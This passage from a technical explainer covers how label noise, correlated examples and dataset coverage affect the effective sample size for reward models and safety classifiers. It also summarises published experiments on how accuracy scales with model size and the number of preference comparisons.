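| 20% | 36% | 27,800 |
| 30% | 16% | 62,500 |
| 40% | 4% | 250,000 |

At 20% noise, 10,000 labels are equivalent to 3,600 clean labels, which would cut the best head size in the earlier invented example from about 740 parameters to about 370.

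Random noise doesn't raise the lowest true error a model can reach, though. In an experiment in *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), accuracy on the true labels approached 100% as the training set grew, even though 45% of the labels were wrong. The noise was of the type the model assumed, which made the task easier. If the developer measures error on noisy test labels, the lowest measured error does rise, because even a perfect model then has a measured error of h.

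Annotators may miss harmful prompts more often than they flag harmless ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) allows the two error rates to differ, and their sum then replaces 2h. If annotators label 25% of harmful prompts as harmless and 5% of harmless prompts as harmful, the sum is 30%, so the effective sample size is 0.7², or 49%, of the rows.

Unequal rates also move the decision threshold. In this example, a prompt whose true probability of being harmful is p gets a harmful label with probability 0.05 + 0.7p, which is above 0.5 only if p is above 0.64. A classifier that matches these labels as well as possible will therefore let through some prompts that are probably harmful. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 corrects this, because 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.4. A developer who sets the threshold on correctly labelled validation data makes the correction without knowing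 the two rates.

If the developer does know the noise rate, another option is to correct the loss. For equal rates, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, give the formula

corrected loss = [(1 − h) × loss for the given label − h × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2h).

Suppose h is 20% and a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.63 if the annotator chose the right label and 3.04 if not. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these average 0.105, the same as the loss on a clean label. The correction removes the bias, but the individual values vary much more, so training still needs more examples than it would with clean labels.

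Developers can also ask several annotators to label each example. If h is 20%, the majority of three independent votes is wrong 10.4% of the time, so 10,000 examples with three votes each are worth about 6,300 clean ones. The same number of labels would cover 30,000 examples with one vote each, which are worth 10,800 clean ones. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that cleaning every example by majority vote takes slightly more labels in total than labelling new examples once. Extra votes make sense when examples are scarce, as real attacks often are, and for test sets, where wrong labels distort every measurement.

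### Noise tests on pretrained models

Pretrained reward models seem to tolerate much more noise than the formula suggests. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets, each with between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons: HH-RLHF (people's choices between responses from Anthropic's models), UltraFeedback (responses and rankings written by AI), LMSYS (users' comparisons of chatbots on a public website) and SafeRLHF (comparisons about safety). They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training comparisons and found that accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% flipped.

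| Base model | Parameters | HH-RLHF (%) | UltraFeedback (%) | LMSYS (%) | SafeRLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama | 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. A model that keeps 90% has an accuracy of 63%, so it has lost 7 of the 20 points between chance and the best accuracy.

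The results also don't clearly contradict the formula. At 30% noise, the formula reduces the effective sample size to 16% of the rows, and in Shen and colleagues' tests, removing most of the rows lowered accuracy only slightly on some datasets. For HH-RLHF, between 10% and 25% of the data was enough to reach over 95% of full accuracy, depending on the base model. If flipping labels were equivalent to removing rows, these models should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy. They kept 79–93%, so the noise did more damage than the formula predicts. SafeRLHF needed at least half its data to reach 95%, and its models kept 85–94%, which roughly fits the formula. Mistakes already in the datasets don't affect this comparison, because flipping another 30% of labels at random multiplies the effective sample size by 0.16 whatever it was before.

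So the apparent tolerance may mostly reflect flat learning curves. Developers can lose many effective examples with little loss of accuracy when the curve is flat, but should expect noise to reduce accuracy substantially when it is still falling steeply. The table also shows no sign that larger models handle noise better. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost the most accuracy on three of the four datasets, although a single bad training run could explain a figure as low as 78.9%.

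Label noise also changes the scores in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. As the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, usually without reversing the order of the two responses. The formula for random noise implies this. With 30% of labels flipped, a response that people would prefer 95% of the time is labeled as preferred only 68% of the time. A reward model that fits those labels correctly gives the two responses scores that differ by 0.75 instead of 2.94. The ranking is the same, but a policy trained on the scores gets a much weaker signal unless the developer rescales them.

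Calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, fell when label noise was added. For UltraFeedback, it dropped from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. A useless model that always predicts 0.5 would have no calibration error in this test, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a dataset is clean.

### Mistakes with a pattern

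The formula assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Diochnos also describes Massart noise, in which the chance varies from one input to another but always stays below one half. The right label is still the more common one for every kind of input, so a large enough dataset reveals it. Learning takes no more examples even if an adversary decides which labels to flip, provided that the adversary can choose only from a random fraction h of them.

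More data stops helping when most of the labels for one kind of input are wrong. Suppose 2% of the training prompts are harmful requests presented as fiction, and annotators mark 80% of them as harmless. Only 1.6% of all labels are wrong, and the formula for random noise would reduce the effective sample size by 6%. But a classifier that can recognise these prompts will learn that they are harmless, and additional labels from the same annotators will make it more confident in that error.

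If annotators mistakenly label harmful requests as safe when they are framed as fiction, extra parameters may make the problem worse. A small probe might be unable to treat fiction separately, in which case it applies what it learned from other harmful requests. A larger model can learn the annotators' mistaken exception. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the larger model will also score better, and the developer will choose it.

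An attacker who can insert whole examples needs very few of them to prevent any guarantee of low error. Diochnos presents a proof, originally by Kearns and Li, that no learning method can guarantee an error below ε if an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples. For a target error of 5%, that fraction is 4.8%. In the proof, the attacker picks a kind of input that makes up 5% of the clean data and adds wrongly labeled examples of it until right and wrong labels are equally common. The right label then can't be determined from any amount of data. This is a worst case, but it is a reason for developers to be more cautious about data from anonymous users than the overall error rate suggests.

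A language model tends to make the same mistake on similar prompts, so the mistakes in its labels often follow a pattern. Asking the same model to check its labels would probably confirm the mistakes.

### Real disagreement

Sometimes annotators disagree because they want different things. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% between annotators who compared responses to general instructions. If all disagreement comes from independent mistakes about a shared right answer, two annotators agree with probability a = (1 − h)² + h². Rearranging this gives

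(1 − 2h)² = 2a − 1,

so a developer can estimate the effective sample size directly from the agreement rate. At 73% agreement, it is 46% of the rows, and h is about 16%.

If the annotators made no mistakes and simply have different preferences, the best a reward model can do is predict the majority's choice. Its maximum accuracy on individual labels is then the share of labels that match the majority. With 73% agreement between annotators, that maximum is between 73% and 84%. It is lowest if some comparisons split people evenly and the rest are unanimous, and highest if every comparison divides people in the same proportion. A reward model with 75% accuracy on such data may already be close to the maximum, in which case neither a larger model nor more comparisons would help much.

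The agreement rate doesn't separate mistakes from real disagreement. Asking the same annotators again some weeks later helps, since people with real preferences mostly repeat their choices. Collecting enough votes to measure how opinion splits on each comparison is usually too expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating the split to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 votes per comparison for splits between 30% and 70%, depending on the confidence required.

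Another method needs less compute and takes one extra training run. The developer trains a reward model on all the data, uses it to score both responses in every comparison, and then trains a new reward model on only the comparisons with the largest difference between the two scores. Lin, Lu and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, used each reward model to train a policy, and asked GPT-4 whether the policy's responses were better than the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged better, using the best subset size for each method.

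| Base model | All comparisons (%) | Best random subset (%) | Best large-difference subset (%) | Comparisons kept in the large-difference subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50 |

The two larger models gained about ten points over the full dataset, which is too much to be chance variation between the 512 test prompts. The five-point gain for OpenLLaMA is less certain. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, so measuring only that accuracy would not have shown the benefit.

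The researchers also had GPT-4 relabel 512 training comparisons twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the fifth of comparisons with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. By GPT-4's judgment, the comparisons with small differences seem to have contained very little usable information.

But filtering out too many comparisons made results worse, which the researchers attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. The method also ignores which response scored higher, so it keeps a comparison even when the first model confidently disagrees with the label. These comparisons are among the most likely to be mislabeled, so it's worth having a person check them.

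### Correlated examples

A dataset can have many comparisons but few prompts. To build InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Every pair of responses in a ranking became a comparison, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. Each comparison's label could hold up to one bit of information, but the whole ranking contains at most 18.5 bits because there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine responses. Some labels add no information because they follow from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

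When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each of the nine responses appeared in eight comparisons, so one pass could train the model on the same response eight times. The researchers fixed this by putting all comparisons from one prompt in the same batch, so the model learned from them in a single update. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response only once. But the batching added no information, so a developer who counts 36 examples for each such prompt will still overestimate how much data the dataset provides.

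The usual correction for correlated examples is the one that applied to test sets earlier. With k comparisons for each prompt and a correlation of ρ between them,

effective sample size = rows / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If there are four comparisons per prompt and the correlation ρ between comparisons on the same prompt is 0.3, 40,000 comparisons are equivalent to 40,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 21,000, independent ones. This formula is exact for simple averages but only a rough guide for training. If the developer doesn't know ρ, the number of distinct prompts is a cautious estimate of the effective sample size, and the number of rows is an upper limit. A direct test is to train the same model on 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 prompts and then on 10,000 comparisons from 2,500 prompts. If the errors are the same, the repeated prompts do little harm.

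Synthetic data causes a similar problem for safety classifiers, since a language model asked for thousands of harmful prompts may produce many versions of the same few. Rewriting each prompt in several ways, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers, can teach a classifier to ignore wording, but it doesn't add new kinds of harm to the training data.

### Coverage and small datasets

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the value of an extra row also depended on the dataset. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain from doubling the training data, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the base model. On all four datasets, larger models gained less from doubling than smaller ones. These gains were on test comparisons from the same dataset as the training data.

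The researchers then evaluated the models on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. More training data often failed to improve the results and sometimes made them worse. On the safety tests, training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, and HH-RLHF was best for reasoning. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much results improve when a model is trained on the whole dataset instead of 10–25% of it.

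They also tested whether comparisons between very different responses are more useful than random ones. Using such comparisons often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger models. They measured how similar the two texts were, whereas Lin, Lu and colleagues measured the difference in reward. Two responses can share nearly all their words and still differ greatly in quality, so the studies don't conflict.

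A small dataset can be enough to train a very good reward model if it is carefully labeled. HelpSteer2 (2024), a dataset from Nvidia, has only about 10,000 pairs of responses, and several annotators rated each response. Nvidia used it to train a reward model with 340 billion parameters, or 34 million per pair, that scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. The size of the base model probably accounts for some of that score, so the score doesn't show how much the careful ratings contributed.

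*Skywork-Reward-V2* selected about 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, using human checks and language models guided by those checks. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the selection did better than the best open reward models with 70 billion parameters. Careful selection made each comparison more valuable, but the developers evidently still expected more data to help, since they used 26 million curated comparisons for their final models.

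For a safety classifier with very few labels, the most useful additions may be examples that differ from existing ones in a single respect. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, tested this with images. They had an AI system edit unsafe images slightly to remove whatever made each one unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. Another model then answered yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had worked and that nothing else had changed. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of those that passed. The final dataset has 1,510 pairs of original and edited images.

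The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of frozen image models, using between 2 and 32 images per class. Adding the edited images improved the probes' F1 and AUROC on new, unedited images. Some of the gain may have come from having more training images, and the result may not carry over to text.

Matched examples should help. A probe on thousands of activations can separate 32 unsafe images from 32 safe ones in many ways, most of which depend on accidental differences such as the background. If the same background appears in both classes, the probe can't use it to tell them apart. For text, a developer could pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic, format and suspicious words, making it harder for the classifier to rely on memorized shortcuts. Near-copies with opposite labels can therefore be more useful than independent examples, although near-copies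 with the same label add little.

### Auditing a dataset

An audit of a few hundred rows can replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The developer can do it before choosing a model size:

1. Draw a random sample of at least 400 rows and have two experienced annotators relabel each one without seeing the original label. Relabel the test set in the same way, or as much of it as the budget allows.
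2. Where the new annotators agree with each other but not with the original label, count a mistake. Where they disagree with each other, count the row as contested.
3. Estimate h from the mistakes, separately for harmful and harmless examples. Then check each source and each type of harm for a much higher rate, and draw extra rows from rare types.
4. Count the distinct prompts after merging near-copies, and find the average number of rows per prompt.
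5. Multiply the corrections for noise and correlation to get a first estimate of the effective sample size.
6. Correct or remove the wrong labels in a larger subset, rerun the learning curve on it, and compare it with the curve for the original labels.

For example, a dataset with 40,000 comparisons, four per prompt, a correlation of 0.3 and 10% wrong labels has an effective sample size of about 13,500 (40,000 × 0.64 / 1.9). Contested rows don't belong in this calculation because they affect the error floor.

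The estimate of h is fairly uncertain with 400 rows. If 20% of the labels in the sample are wrong, the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from 27% to 46% of the rows. Relabelling 1,600 rows narrows that range to between 31% and 41%. The best model's error on held-out rows with the original labels provides a check without more relabelling. Since measured error is h + (1 − 2h)e, the rate of random noise can't be higher than that error. If the model's error is 12%, either an estimate of 20% is too high or the labelling mistakes follow a pattern that the model has learned. The check doesn't work on training rows, because a large model can memorize their wrong labels.

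Safety classifiers with very low false-positive rates need especially clean test data. If 0.5% of the test prompts labeled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, ten times the rate Anthropic reported in real traffic. The developer should therefore have someone read every test prompt labeled harmless that the classifier flags.

The new learning curve is the best measure of the effective sample size because it doesn't depend on the noise formula. If 5,000 corrected rows give the same test error as 9,000 original ones, each original row is worth about 0.56 of a corrected one. The developer should run this comparison with at least two model sizes. If the larger model improves more after the corrections, it was probably fitting the labeling mistakes, and the clean data may support a larger model. If both improve equally, correcting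 the remaining labels will lower the error without changing which size is best. If the corrections make no difference, the money is better spent on new prompts, starting with the types of harm the audit found to be rare.

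## What published reward model experiments show about size and data

Published experiments test much larger models and datasets than a typical developer can afford, up to 175 billion parameters in one case and 15 million comparisons in another. Several teams have trained reward models at many combinations of model size and dataset size and reported how much held-out accuracy changed with each doubling. Doubling either one usually helps, but estimates of the gain from doubling model size differ by more than a factor of four.

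### The early experiments

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The training sets contained 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, in which labellers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two short summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, accuracy rises by about 3 points from the smallest dataset to the largest, and by about 11 from the smallest model to the largest.

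Larger models also did better on other kinds of text. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time. One with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. The gain was 1.7 points per doubling of model size, almost the same as on Reddit posts. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model preferred the correct version 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%.

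A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported nearly the opposite result. The system answered questions by searching the web and quoting sources, and people chose the better answer from each pair. The researchers used versions of GPT-3 with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters and about 16,000 training comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameter count raised accuracy by only about 0.4.

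They describe the trend with size as noisier. On their 5,500 evaluation comparisons, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 0.6 points, which is larger than the gain from doubling the model's size. The largest model is 230 times the size of the smallest, so accuracy increases by about 3 points over the whole range. That increase is large enough to measure, but three sizes are too few to determine much about the shape of the trend.

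Anthropic published a formula. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For comparisons in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses, accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

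where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm next to the formula. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 point, and doubling the model adds 0.5. With base 10, the gains are only 0.45 and 0.2. Natural logarithms are the usual convention in machine learning, and they also put the gain from data close to OpenAI's figures, so they are the more likely reading.

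The formula covers only the helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues also collected harmlessness data by asking people to provoke harmful responses. When they trained on both kinds, accuracy still rose roughly logarithmically with model size and the amount of data, but less regularly.

Larger models were also less sensitive to how the mixed data was weighted. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. A developer who combines several kinds of preference data may therefore gain more from a larger model than the formula implies.

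### Converting model size into data

If doubling the model adds s points and doubling the data adds d points, then doubling the model has the same effect as multiplying the data by 2^(s/d). The table gives this factor for the three experiments. Bai and colleagues' factor doesn't depend on which logarithm base they used, because the base cancels in s/d.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training comparisons | Gain from doubling data (points) | Gain from doubling the model (points) | Doubling the model is worth |
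|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 times the data |
| Nakano and colleagues | 760 million to 175 billion | up to 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 times the data |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | up to about 90,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 times the data |

These differences are large enough to change whether a developer should collect more data or use a larger model. A developer with 100,000 comparisons could replace an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. Getting the same accuracy gain from data alone would take about 60,000 more comparisons at Nakano and colleagues' rate, but about 3.4 million more at Stiennon and colleagues' rate.

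### Why the exchange rates differ

The gains from more data are largest in the experiment with the fewest comparisons and smallest in the one with the most, as a power law with an error floor would predict. Three experiments on different tasks aren't enough to establish that trend, but the data gains need no special explanation. The gains from model size are harder to explain.

If size helps less as models get larger, that would fit the WebGPT result, since its models were the largest, but not Anthropic's. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Anthropic's range is about 0.8 billion parameters, compared with 1.4 billion for the summarization models. Anthropic's models should then have gained the most from each doubling, but they gained less than a third as much as the summarization models.

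Label noise doesn't explain the reversal either. Labellers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. By the earlier formula for agreement, random mistakes in the test labels would shrink a true gain of one point to about 0.66 points in the summarization data and about 0.51 in Anthropic's. But they shrink the gains from size and data by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Mistakes in the training labels reduce the effective sample size by a constant factor, which doesn't change the gain per doubling if accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. After correcting for noise in the test labels, doubling the model size would still add about 2.7 points in the summarization experiment and about 1 point in Anthropic's.

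The responses also came from models of very different sizes. Many of the summaries came from models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, most of the WebGPT answers from a 175-billion-parameter model, and most of Anthropic's responses from 52-billion-parameter models. A reward model might miss the differences between two responses if it is much smaller than the model that generated them.

Bai and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained models on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. The learning curves changed fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted them. The researchers suggest this may be because a model with about 6 billion parameters generated the data. If the generating model's size were the whole explanation, the WebGPT reward models should have improved sharply as they approached 175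 billion parameters, but Nakano and colleagues describe only a weak trend.

That experiment is still the best evidence on why the rates differ, because it changed the dataset but kept the same laboratory and base models. It also suggests that Stiennon and colleagues' 1.8 points may average a sudden improvement with flatter stretches, since their models covered the same range of sizes.

The task may also matter. WebGPT's answers included quoted sources, which Nakano and colleagues say make claims much easier to check. A reward model given this evidence may need less knowledge of its own, so a small one could do nearly as well as a large one. Training the same models with and without the quotations would test this. In Anthropic's experiments, earlier training could have helped the small models perform closer to the large ones. The company first trained all of them on comparisons built from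 Reddit, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

With so many possible causes, a developer shouldn't rely on another project's exchange rate between model size and data. The developer can measure it by training two model sizes, each on half of the data and on all of it. Three runs for each of these four settings makes twelve training runs. The result applies only near those sizes, but the developer is usually choosing among sizes in that range.

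### Experiments with more than a million comparisons

Meta collected more than a million comparisons in batches for its Llama 2 chatbots. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the dataset as it grew. The larger models were generally more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising at the last batch.

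Going much further requires labels that people have already provided for other reasons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built 15 million comparisons from StackExchange by pairing answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a single pass and measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds:

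- **Adversarial tests** contain responses with planted errors, or well-written responses that miss the point. The loss fell as a power law for models of every size.
- **Objective tests** have right answers, as in mathematics, programming and factual questions. The larger models followed a power law on more of these tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- **Subjective tests** record the preferences of particular people or AI judges. The loss showed no clear trend with size or data.

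Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend on subjective tests partly to style. As training continued, the models became less influenced by features such as length, but some subjective tests favour longer or more elaborate responses. A reward model can therefore get better at recognising correct answers while its score on a subjective test stays flat. The source of the data may also contribute, since votes on technical answers are limited evidence of what chatbot users like.

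The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons. The researchers think the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. This was a single run, so the drop may not happen again, but a loss curve that stopped at 10 million comparisons would not have predicted it.

The source of the comparisons mattered more than any doubling in the early experiments. Before choosing StackExchange, the team trained three 7-billion-parameter models, each on 800,000 pairs from a different website. On RewardBench, the Quora model scored 69.0%, the Reddit model 77.0% and the StackExchange model 84.4%.

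Forum data can also help developers who have far fewer labels. The researchers fine-tuned their forum-trained models on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human comparisons. Scores on many important parts of the benchmarks rose by more than 5%, and the gains were largest with little data, exceeding 10% in some cases. More prior training on forum votes brought larger gains.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that trains a reward model in two stages. The model first learns, without human labels, to recognise whether responses came from the same policy, and is then tuned on human comparisons. Loss in the first stage fell as a power law with model size and with computation. That loss measures how well the model distinguishes policies, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy on human preferences improves.

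### Measuring the trained policy

Most developers care less about a reward model's accuracy than about the policy they train with it. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared policies trained with reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The larger reward models improved the policies only modestly.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports larger gains in creative writing. Its reward models are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict instead of scoring each one. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories. The researchers used those labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then trained writing policies on the smaller judges' verdicts. The 32-billion-parameter judge also rated the finished policies.

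In a formula fitted to 16 combinations of judge and policy, doubling the judge's size added 136 Elo points to the policy when the judge wrote only a verdict, a lead that means winning about 69% of comparisons. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, doubling its size added 116 points. Training with a 14-billion-parameter judge produced a better 4-billion-parameter policy than training with any smaller judge of the same type, so a reward model can usefully be larger than the policy.

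The one reversal was among judges that reasoned first, where the judge with 8 billion parameters produced a policy rated 1,488 and the judge with 14 billion produced one rated 1,437. At that gap, the first policy would win about 57% of comparisons with the second. Raychev and colleagues did not average over random seeds, so the difference could be chance.

Their results also show that a more accurate judge may not produce a better policy. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on held-out comparisons at every size, but verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched tests. This ranking depends on the 32-billion-parameter judge, which also writes only verdicts. When the researchers used a different judge on a small sample, the policies from verdict-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which policies were better.

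Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, covered a much wider range of data. They tuned every weight of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers, so the researchers could look up the "true" reward of any response. Each smaller reward model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest average true reward it reached, compared with choosing at random, closely followed

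gain = a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with accurate labels. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the accurate ones, it still explained about 95%.

Under this formula, the gain from each tenfold increase in data shrinks slowly. Going from 100,000 to 1 million comparisons would bring about 90% of the gain from going from 10,000 to 100,000, whatever the values of a and b, although the researchers didn't test as many as a million. An ordinary logarithm, which gives the same gain for every tenfold increase, fitted the results almost as well.

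The square root comes from a simple model of selection. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is about σ√(2 ln m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so even knowing each one's exact quality would allow a gain of only about σ√(2 ln 2M). Doubling the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises that limit by only about 3%, from 4.45σ to 4.60σ.

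The limit contains no term for the size of the reward model, because the theory assumes that all knowledge of quality comes from the comparisons. A pretrained network can already distinguish good responses from bad ones to some extent, and a larger network can probably do so better. The experiment also used 300 comparisons for each prompt, so its 10,000 comparisons cover only about 33 prompts. A developer with 10,000 comparisons on 10,000 prompts has much more varied data, so they can't use this curve to estimate the expected gain.

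### Whether a reward model can be too large

None of these experiments shows a size beyond which a pretrained reward model reliably gets worse, even though some of the models had far more parameters than training comparisons. The largest judge in the creative-writing experiment had about 640,000 parameters per comparison, the 13-billion-parameter summarization model had 1.6 million on the smallest dataset, and the largest WebGPT reward model had 11 million.

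These results don't rule out such a size. Most of these researchers trained their models for a single pass through the data, and a developer who makes many passes through a small dataset could get a different result. Few of the experiments had enough repeated runs to detect a small decline at the largest size, and Nakano and colleagues' trend with size was noisy enough to obscure one.

Practical limits may restrict a reward model's size before the amount of training data does. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. A larger reward model also needs more computation for every response it scores during policy training, whereas the developer collects extra labels only once.

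### Estimates for three amounts of data

A dataset of 10,000 comparisons is in the range of the WebGPT experiment and at the low end of the summarization experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and 10,000 is well above that level. Another 10,000 comparisons would probably add one or two points of accuracy. Doubling the model's size might add 0.4 to 1.8 points, but confirming even a 1.1-point gain could require setting aside a third of the dataset for testing. Starting from a model already trained on millions of preferences is more promising and requires no new labels.

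Doubling a dataset of 100,000 comparisons takes another 100,000 labels and probably adds about one point. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one would add between 1.3 and 5.6 points at the published rates. A gain of 1.3 points may not justify the extra computation, but a gain of 5.6 would be very hard to match by buying labels. The twelve-run test is most useful at this dataset size, because there is enough data to measure the gains and both labels and parameters are expensive to add.

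A developer with 1 million comparisons can still expect more data to help, because Meta's reward models were still improving at about that point. But doubling the data would take another million labels, and the benefit depends on what the reward model has to judge. WorldPM suggests that models of any size keep getting better at spotting errors with more data. On questions with right answers, a small model may learn little from the extra data, so the developer should try a larger one first. On matters of taste, more data or more parameters may not help, so the developer should check how often annotators agree before paying for either.

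## What published safety classifier experiments show about size and data

Larger safety classifiers usually do better in published experiments, but the gain can be hard to see on standard benchmarks. The gain is mostly fewer false alarms on harmless text and better detection of unfamiliar attacks, and many benchmarks measure neither. F1 scores for classifiers trained to give only a label have improved very little beyond 3 or 4 billion parameters.

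Safety classifier experiments are harder to interpret than reward model experiments because the number of examples in the rarer class limits the fit, and a low false-positive rate is hard to measure.

### Measuring a low false-positive rate

Suppose 100 of a million chatbot exchanges are harmful. A classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 90 of them and also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges. Raising the detection rate to 95% would catch five more harmful exchanges, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 500 false alarms.

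If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, the 3/n limit given earlier implies only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A classifier with a 0.1% rate would still flag none of them about 5% of the time. Most tests produce a few false positives, and the developer then needs many more prompts to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

| False positives in 3,000 prompts | Measured rate (%) | 95% upper limit (%) | Prompts needed for a 0.1% limit with this many false positives |
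|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 17,000 |

Choosing the threshold has the same problem. To aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a developer might set the threshold at the fourth-highest score among 3,000 harmless validation prompts, so that only three score above it. The threshold then depends on a single prompt, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.29%. If the developer does this for two model sizes, one may detect more attacks only because its threshold happened to be lower.

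### The rarer class

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small classifiers that can run on ordinary processors. They used distillation, which means that a large model labels the training data and smaller models learn to reproduce its labels. The large model was Llama Guard 3 8B, and it sorted prompts from public datasets into seven kinds of harm or none. The main training set had 75,022 prompts, but the rarest category, self-harm, had only about 1,300 examples. By the one-in-ten rule, that is enough for 130 parameters.

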